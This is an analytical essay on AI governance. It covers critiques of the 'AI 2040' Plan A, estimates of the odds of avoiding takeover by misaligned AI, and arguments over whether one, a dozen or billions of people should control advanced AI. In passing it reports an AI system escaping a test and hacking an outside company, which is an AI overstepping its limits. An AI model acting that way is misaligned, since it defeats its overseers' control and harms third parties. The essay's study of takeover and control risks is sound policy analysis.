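Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise its drafts, explained his remaining objections in an essay, "Selective Optimism". He argues that an optimistic forecast hides which parts its authors want and which they only think they can get. His main example is the handover to AI. The project's scenario moves from a science of alignment in 2038 to the handover in 2040, and he thinks this is too fast for most people to understand it and consent. The scenario also seems to leave the decision to international regulators, when the citizens of each country might want to decide how much power AI should have.

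Mowshowitz replies that any story has to follow one path and give dates, and that the authors would prefer a slower handover too. He defends the format fairly but largely concedes Ngo's point. Alexander would delay the last step to superintelligence until 2100 if necessary, but in his account that step comes after the handover.

Ngo also thinks the plan encourages the race it is meant to end, because it treats rivalry between the United States and China as inevitable. He expects both governments to worry more about how AI affects politics at home. He thinks a deal would be more likely to hold if it grew out of domestic regulation, and that one imposed from the top could help leaders consolidate power. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, and now thinks the United States should regulate its companies first and then invite China to do the same, partly because Chinese developers depend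 heavily on American progress.

Other critics think the plan underestimates the rivalry. Mowshowitz reports the view that China would never sign a deal that kept it in second place and that the United States would never give up first place. Cotra adds that publishing all research would wipe out some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world. Alexander answers that China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. That is a better explanation of why China might agree than of why the United States would.

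Ngo's last objection is that there may be time for less drastic measures, because he expects that in 10 to 20 years control of AI will be about as important as control of the American or Chinese military is today. He based this partly on AI not having made far-reaching scientific breakthroughs, but AI has since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. His broader observation, that AI has changed the economy and politics less than people would have predicted from its high test scores, is harder to dismiss.

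A reader of the original announcement asked why governments wouldn't take over the AI companies, which would be popular and arguably legal. That would reduce the plan's dozens of controllers back to a handful. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the plan the best blueprint so far but says its weakest point is people's conduct rather than the technology. Inspectors can count chips, but a president still has to act on their reports.

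### More controllers, less time

Cotra doubts that governments should try to keep several AI companies evenly matched, even though doing so would stop any one of them from dominating. A tighter race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe, because a company that pauses for longer than its lead loses first place.

A simple model shows how quickly that time shrinks. Suppose n developers will each reach some dangerous level of capability at a random moment within the same 12 months. The average gap between the first and the second is

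12 / (n + 1) months

On average, the leader has four months to spare with two developers, two months with five, and about four weeks with twelve. Kokotajlo thinks solving alignment will probably take more than a year.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, has estimated how the time available would affect safety under different American policies. Hamamoto reports the figures, which assume that the government tries each policy from early 2029. The second column gives the time between AI that can automate programming and AI that could take over the world. The last column gives the range of odds that five *AI 2040* authors put on each policy happening.

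| Policy | Time available | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds of it happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage China's AI and use the time gained | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| Regulate at home | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| Race | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland is not confident in the exact numbers, and the authors naturally favor their own plan. Kokotajlo became more hopeful after an OpenAI system escaped from a test in July and hacked an outside company. He raised his odds for Plan A to 18% and cut his odds for a race to 20%.

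In principle, an agreement can remove the conflict between safety and sharing control. If everyone has to stop at the same level, a company can spend a year on safety without falling behind, however many rivals it has. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose using such an agreement to gain as much time as possible. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed safely, while people keep using existing applications. But a halt would probably preserve today's ranking, with a few American companies in front. Plan A would let others catch up, but it would also let AI progress continue.

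The extra controllers become a danger if the deal breaks down. By then the world might have 100 times as many chips, which Kokotajlo guesses would make AI research go about ten times as fast. Dozens of companies would start out even, each knowing the others' methods, and the race would be much closer and faster than the one the deal had stopped. The plan's safeguard is to fit new data centres with self-destruct switches that both the United States and China can use. As a cruder alternative, each country could build its data centres near the other, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so that the owner would destroy them rather than let the other side's army capture them. Kokotajlo admits that using the switches in peacetime would crash the economy, so a government might hesitate to use them until its rival was already far ahead.

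## Is it safer for one, a dozen or billions to control advanced AI?

Each additional controller makes it harder for one person to rule everyone else, but also gives one more person the means to do terrible harm. Writers who expect AI to obey its operators therefore disagree about how many operators there should be. In 2026 two of them, Seth Herd and a forum writer known as cousin_it, exchanged around ten rounds of drafts over about a month, revising to answer each other's arguments, but they still disagreed at the end.

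### Two views of absolute power

Cousin_it argues that people have usually suffered more when their rulers had more power over them and answered to nobody. Leopold II treated the Belgians decently but was monstrous to the people of the Congo, over whom he had far more power. A ruler with obedient AI would not need to exploit anyone's labour but could still harm people, as the early United States did when it took land from Native Americans, whose labour it did not need. Even a well-meaning ruler might force a religion or an ideology on everyone. Cousin_it doubts that a wise AI adviser would prevent this, because rulers like advisers who agree with them and would order that kind of AI.

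The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a similar danger in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He fears that elites who no longer needed ordinary people would undo reforms such as public education, retreat into isolated palaces and eventually see no reason for the masses to exist. He considers the closest precedent to be what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Carvalho presents this scenario as a catastrophe worth guarding against and does not claim it is the most likely outcome.

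Herd takes nearly the opposite view in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). Herd argues that most people wish others more good than harm, and that circumstances shape their behavior and, over time, their character. On this account, past rulers did most of their harm out of fear, greed or ignorance, because they could lose their lives along with their thrones, could get richer only by taking from others, and had advisers who lied to them. A single ruler with a loyal artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be safe, unimaginably rich and well informed. Herd concludes that such a person would probably become kinder over decades or centuries, and puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%. The remaining 1–10% includes rule by a sadist, which could be worse than extinction.

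Despite their disagreement, Herd and cousin_it would both prefer that nobody built superintelligence, or that it acted on good values of its own. Herd later said that cousin_it was mainly warning against putting an elite in charge, that Herd was mainly warning against giving everyone an AI capable of taking over the world, and that people should do neither.

### Does power corrupt?

Laboratory experiments give some support to each side. In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis had students manage workers in a simulated company. Some managers could change the workers' pay or dismiss them, while others could only persuade them. The managers with more power thought less of their workers' performance and preferred to keep their distance from them. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders divide money between themselves and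 their followers. Leaders with more followers and more freedom of choice were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Nobody could overthrow these leaders, so fear of losing power does not explain their behaviour. Herd could reply that the leaders wanted the money, and that a ruler who already had everything would not.

Other experiments fit Herd's theory better. Jon Maner and Nicole Mead (2010), in *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power*, found that most leaders acted in their group's interest. Leaders who craved dominance withheld information and sidelined skilled members, but only when they might lose their position. They stopped when their group had to compete with another group, presumably because they needed its best members to win. This second finding fits the theory less well, because Herd expects rivalry to make rulers worse. But rivalry may not help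 people ruled by AI controllers, since a controller with an AI workforce would not need its subjects' skills to beat a rival.

Power may also bring out traits people already have. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012) that feeling powerful made people more selfish if morality mattered little to how they saw themselves, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. All these experiments were short and had small stakes, so they are weak evidence of how a person would behave while ruling the world for a century.

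Herd's main historical example is Russian serfdom in its last decades. Nobles exploited their serfs mostly for income, and some of the worst abuses apparently came when a noble faced financial ruin. Deliberate cruelty was rarer. Herd learned about the period entirely by asking AI models, so the example is weak evidence on its own, but the claim that nobles kept serfs mainly for the money is hardly controversial.

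The exceptions matter more when one person rules everybody. In 1768 the Russian authorities convicted a noblewoman, Darya Saltykova, of killing 38 of her serfs, after years of unsuccessful complaints against her. She gained nothing from these deaths and lost valuable workers. The damage she did was limited because she owned one set of estates among thousands.

A reader of Herd's essay summed up its argument as "the real dictatorship has never been tried" and objected that ordinary evil is a willingness to do great harm for a small gain. In the reader's view, people who tortured others for profit were evil even if they would have stopped once it stopped being profitable. Herd answers that a ruler with a superintelligence could outproduce everyone else, so profit would no longer be a motive. Leopold is a difficult case for this reply because he was already a wealthy king, and the Congolese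 were no threat to his throne, but he still wanted money for palaces and monuments. A ruler who had everything on Earth might likewise want more.

Herd also blames ignorance for many deaths under dictators. In 1959 a Soviet party boss promised Khrushchev that his region, Ryazan, would triple its meat production. He kept the promise by slaughtering so many animals that production collapsed, and then killed himself. An honest superintelligence would have exposed the scheme at once. But some rulers have punished people for telling them the truth. When the defence minister Peng Dehuai criticized the Great Leap Forward to Mao in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued the policy through the worst of the famine. Herd thinks a ruler would find it hard to forget having ordered an AI to lie, but an order to be tactful might be easier to forget.

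Another objection is that a comfortable ruler may never try to become a better person. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and a superintelligence could supply endless distractions from doing so. One reader of the debate imagined giving a three-year-old an AI that granted every wish, which would make the child perfectly secure but would not make it grow up.

The same reader noticed that Herd's optimism requires the ruler to remain open to change for a very long time. A ruler with a 1% chance each year of asking the AI for help in becoming wiser has a 95% chance of asking at least once in 300 years. But suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that the ruler does something that permanently rules this out, such as editing their own mind to remove all doubt. Whichever happens first determines the outcome, so the chance of the good outcome can never exceed about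 50%. Neither rate is known, and Herd does not show that the first is much higher than the second.

A secure ruler might also want admiration badly enough to shape everyone's opinions. Herd accepts this but expects the ruler to find that making people happy is the easiest way to win their approval. That may be true of most rulers, but a ruler whose AI could engineer approval directly might find that easier.

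### Why not give it to everyone?

Cousin_it would instead let many people own AI. If someone made a virus in a basement, someone else could make a cure, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. Threatening the whole world gets harder as defences improve, so people would mostly use small AIs for self-reliance and local resistance to power. Cousin_it also points to India, which had repeated famines under British rule and none on that scale after independence. The example supports giving power to the people it affects through a vote and a free press, but not giving everyone the means to make weapons.

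Herd replies that a gun gives each owner a small, fixed amount of power, whereas the owner of an AI could use it to invent new weapons or build a stronger AI. Defenders would have to win in every field, while an attacker needs only one weapon that nobody can stop. To prevent anyone from developing such a weapon, someone would have to watch every laboratory and computer, and would then hold the absolute power that distributing AI was meant to prevent.

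This dispute depends on the balance between attack and defence. Cousin_it concedes that someone could build an unstoppable weapon in a basement, but regards mistreatment by overlords as much more certain. Herd supports open-weight models for now and perhaps for another generation, and changes sides only when AI could threaten humanity's existence. Herd also doubts that governments would let everyone have the strongest AI, citing the American order that shut off Claude Fable 5. The practical question may therefore be whether the public could use weaker AI to restrain the few who control stronger AI. Herd doubts it could, because the leader could probably use whatever stopped the public's weapons to stop its resistance too.

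One reader of the debate preferred an arrangement closer to today's, in which companies sell access to nearly everyone and block dangerous requests. People would choose the restrictions democratically, and it would be much harder for a company, a hacker or a head of state to seize the system. Billions of people would benefit from advanced AI without each of them controlling it. The hard part, which the plan leaves unsolved, is finding someone to run the system who could not take it over.

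### One malevolent controller among twelve

Suppose that each controller has a 5% chance of being malevolent, meaning that they would use unlimited power to cause enormous suffering. This is in the middle of Herd's range. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n controllers is malevolent is

1 − 0.95^n

The table compares this with the probability that more than half of them are.

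| Number of controllers | At least one is malevolent | A majority is malevolent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 12 | 46% | About 1 in 2 million |
| 8.2 billion | Practically certain | Practically impossible |

If attack is so much stronger than defence that one controller can defeat all the others, a single malevolent controller is enough to cause disaster. The middle column then gives the risk, and one controller is much safer than twelve. If a majority can always restrain a minority, disaster requires at least seven malevolent controllers out of twelve. The last column then gives the risk, and twelve controllers are vastly safer than one. Herd and cousin_it could accept every number in the table and still disagree, because they have different expectations about what attackers could do.

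The truth is probably somewhere in between. Let q be the chance that a malevolent controller defeats all the others. The chance that one of twelve does so is

1 − (1 − 0.05q)^12

This is below the 5% risk from a single ruler if q is less than about 8.5%, or one in twelve. With 8.2 billion controllers, q would have to be below about one in eight billion. A dozen controllers could therefore be safer than one even if defences failed fairly often, but giving everyone control would be safer only if they almost never failed.

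The controllers' chances of being malevolent are unlikely to be independent, because the same events can make all of them worse. Coups and purges would leave mostly ruthless people in control, whereas most of those who gained control by winning customers and elections might be tolerable. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a brutal struggle, after which each controller has a 50% chance of being malevolent, and that otherwise none of them is. Each controller still has a 5% chance overall. But the probability that at least one of the twelve is malevolent falls from 46% to 10%, while the probability that a majority is rises from 1 in 2 million to about 4%, which removes most of the protection that requiring a majority seemed to offer.

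Controllers can also influence one another after they gain power. If one of a dozen starts building weapons in secret, the other eleven have a reason to do the same, and the most scrupulous of them may lose.

The same arithmetic applies to unusually good people, and here it favors having a dozen controllers. If each controller has a 10% chance of being generous enough to look after strangers, there is a 72% chance that at least one of twelve is, compared with 10% for a single ruler. But the calculation above is incomplete because it treats everyone who isn't malevolent as safe, when twelve controllers who wish nobody harm could still let people starve.

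### The case for many controllers

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds technology research, argues that people have examined the dangers of a multipolar world much more closely than those of a single controller. An organisation with final authority over AI would attract ruthless people, who would fight for the top job. Attackers would need to break into or extort only one target. Rivals who saw such an organisation forming might start a war to prevent it, so even trying to create a safe one could be dangerous. This last point is a good reply to Herd, who starts with a ruler whose power is already secure and says less about how anyone would get there.

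Mistakes are also easier to correct when there are several independent projects. If the first superintelligence had a hidden flaw and no rivals, the flaw might be impossible to fix, whereas competing systems might not share it. According to the essay, when companies release models, the public regularly finds problems that the companies' testers missed. But most of this benefit comes from openness. Twelve controllers who kept their models secret would have twelve small teams of testers, which is better than one team but much worse than testing by the public.

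The essay suggests building AI as many specialised services, none of which can run everything, and compares this to secure software. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, gives each component access only to what it needs, so an intruder who takes over one component can't reach the rest. The institute also wants personal AI agents that find trading partners and negotiate for their owners, which could help large groups agree without a central authority. These are sensible projects, but the institute admits that the risks are hard to compare and only calls for more work on multipolar futures.

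### Competition between obedient AIs

Rivalry could also lead decent controllers to a result that none of them wanted. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several such stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In one, companies adopt software that automates management, and those without it fall behind. The automated companies then trade mainly with one another, faster than people can follow. Goods become so cheap that courts and regulators find no harm to act on, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

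Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks keeping up with the automated companies instead of dropping out, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Persuading one company to behave better would achieve little, because another would take its place.

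Readers have questioned how efficient these companies need to be. Real firms can stay wasteful for years, and customers sometimes punish those that go too far. A more important difficulty arises if AI is obedient. Critch's companies end up with objectives that nobody understands, but a company whose AI obeyed its owners would not let them suffocate. The process might still ruin everyone who didn't own a company.

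In another of Critch's stories, disaster strikes even though no system disobeys. Two countries build systems to detect an attack and order them to retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions, both carry out their orders, and everyone dies. Putting officers in charge of the final decision doesn't help if they have orders to trust the system. Although each country wanted only to deter the other, the arrangement between them caused the disaster.

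The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, distinguishes two problems that writers often conflate. The first occurs in situations like an arms race, where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and a reliable agreement would make both better off. He is fairly optimistic about this kind of problem because better technology should make agreements easier. The second is harder because one competitor's values give it an advantage, so it has no reason to agree to stop.

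Carlsmith thinks an agent's values may affect how well it competes for resources. If so, the strategy-stealing assumption, which he names after an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is false. It holds that someone who wants to help people and someone who wants to fill the universe with paperclips can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they finally use them. Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, but anyone who wanted to live in the galaxy would not. If a locust started at the same size as its rival and gained 1% on it in each round of expansion, it would be 2.7 times as large as the rival after 100 rounds and about 145 times as large after 500.

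More ordinary differences could have the same effect. A controller who refuses to lie, has fragile human beings to protect, or stops to consider whether a plan is wrong gives up options that a rival can use. Kinder controllers could therefore lose even if every AI obeyed its orders.

The size of this disadvantage depends on whether established territory is easy to defend. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, in which case locusts could not take what others had already settled. On that view, ignoring locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people predict the course of space wars.

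Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), doubts that competition destroys good values, because it produced ours. Groups whose members help one another outcompete less cooperative groups, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. Competition doesn't make everything alike either. Plankton compete in a nearly uniform ocean and are still very diverse, partly because when one species becomes common, others benefit from evolving ways to exploit it.

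Millidge says this happens only when competitors have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, and deal with each other repeatedly and remember who cheated. If one controller is stronger than any other but weaker than all the others combined, the others can still unite against it. A dozen comparable controllers would meet these conditions fairly well with one another, but not with their subjects, who would have little power and nothing to trade. The evidence from evolution therefore suggests that the controllers might treat their equals decently, but it gives no comparable reason to expect them to treat anyone else that way.

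A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values?* pointed out that a sufficiently capable AI could cooperate without caring about anyone, by working out when helping others is in its interest. The danger with human controllers is that such an AI would also tell them exactly when they could safely stop cooperating.

Carlsmith would prevent locusts from arising or growing, perhaps by limiting military power, reproduction or the settlement of space. This frightens him, because the authority that decided which values were too dangerous might itself become a tyrant. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. He would still prefer to restrain competition, though he thinks a world without such restraint might be less bleak than it sounds. It would still contain intelligent and possibly conscious beings, and might resemble nature,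 which some people admire and others find horrifying.

### What a dozen shares with each extreme

Twelve people could control advanced AI by jointly running one superintelligence, like the directors of a company, or by each commanding a rival one. The first arrangement would be a singleton with twelve people at the top. Herd thinks a small, cooperative group with one system would be safer than a single ruler, because the others could overrule a sadistic member and none of them would gain from a power struggle.

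A dozen rivals would have absolute power over their subjects but would not be safe from one another. Herd considers this combination especially dangerous because fear would push the rivals towards drastic action and towards believing whatever justified it. Cousin_it, who disagrees with Herd about almost everything else concerning rulers, also expects several competing rulers to be worse than one, because those who spent least on ordinary people would tend to win.

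A dozen rivals who controlled advanced AI would be as independent of everyone else as a single ruler. Their subjects could not vote them out or deprive them of anything they needed, and if all twelve made the same moral error, such as indifference to animals or to conscious machines, there might never be anyone with the power to oppose them. As in a world where billions control AI, one reckless member could start a war, and all would be under pressure to copy whoever was winning. But a dozen are few enough to inspect one another's data centres and meet in one room. Someone fleeing one of them could also ask the other eleven for asylum, an option that a single ruler's subjects would not have.
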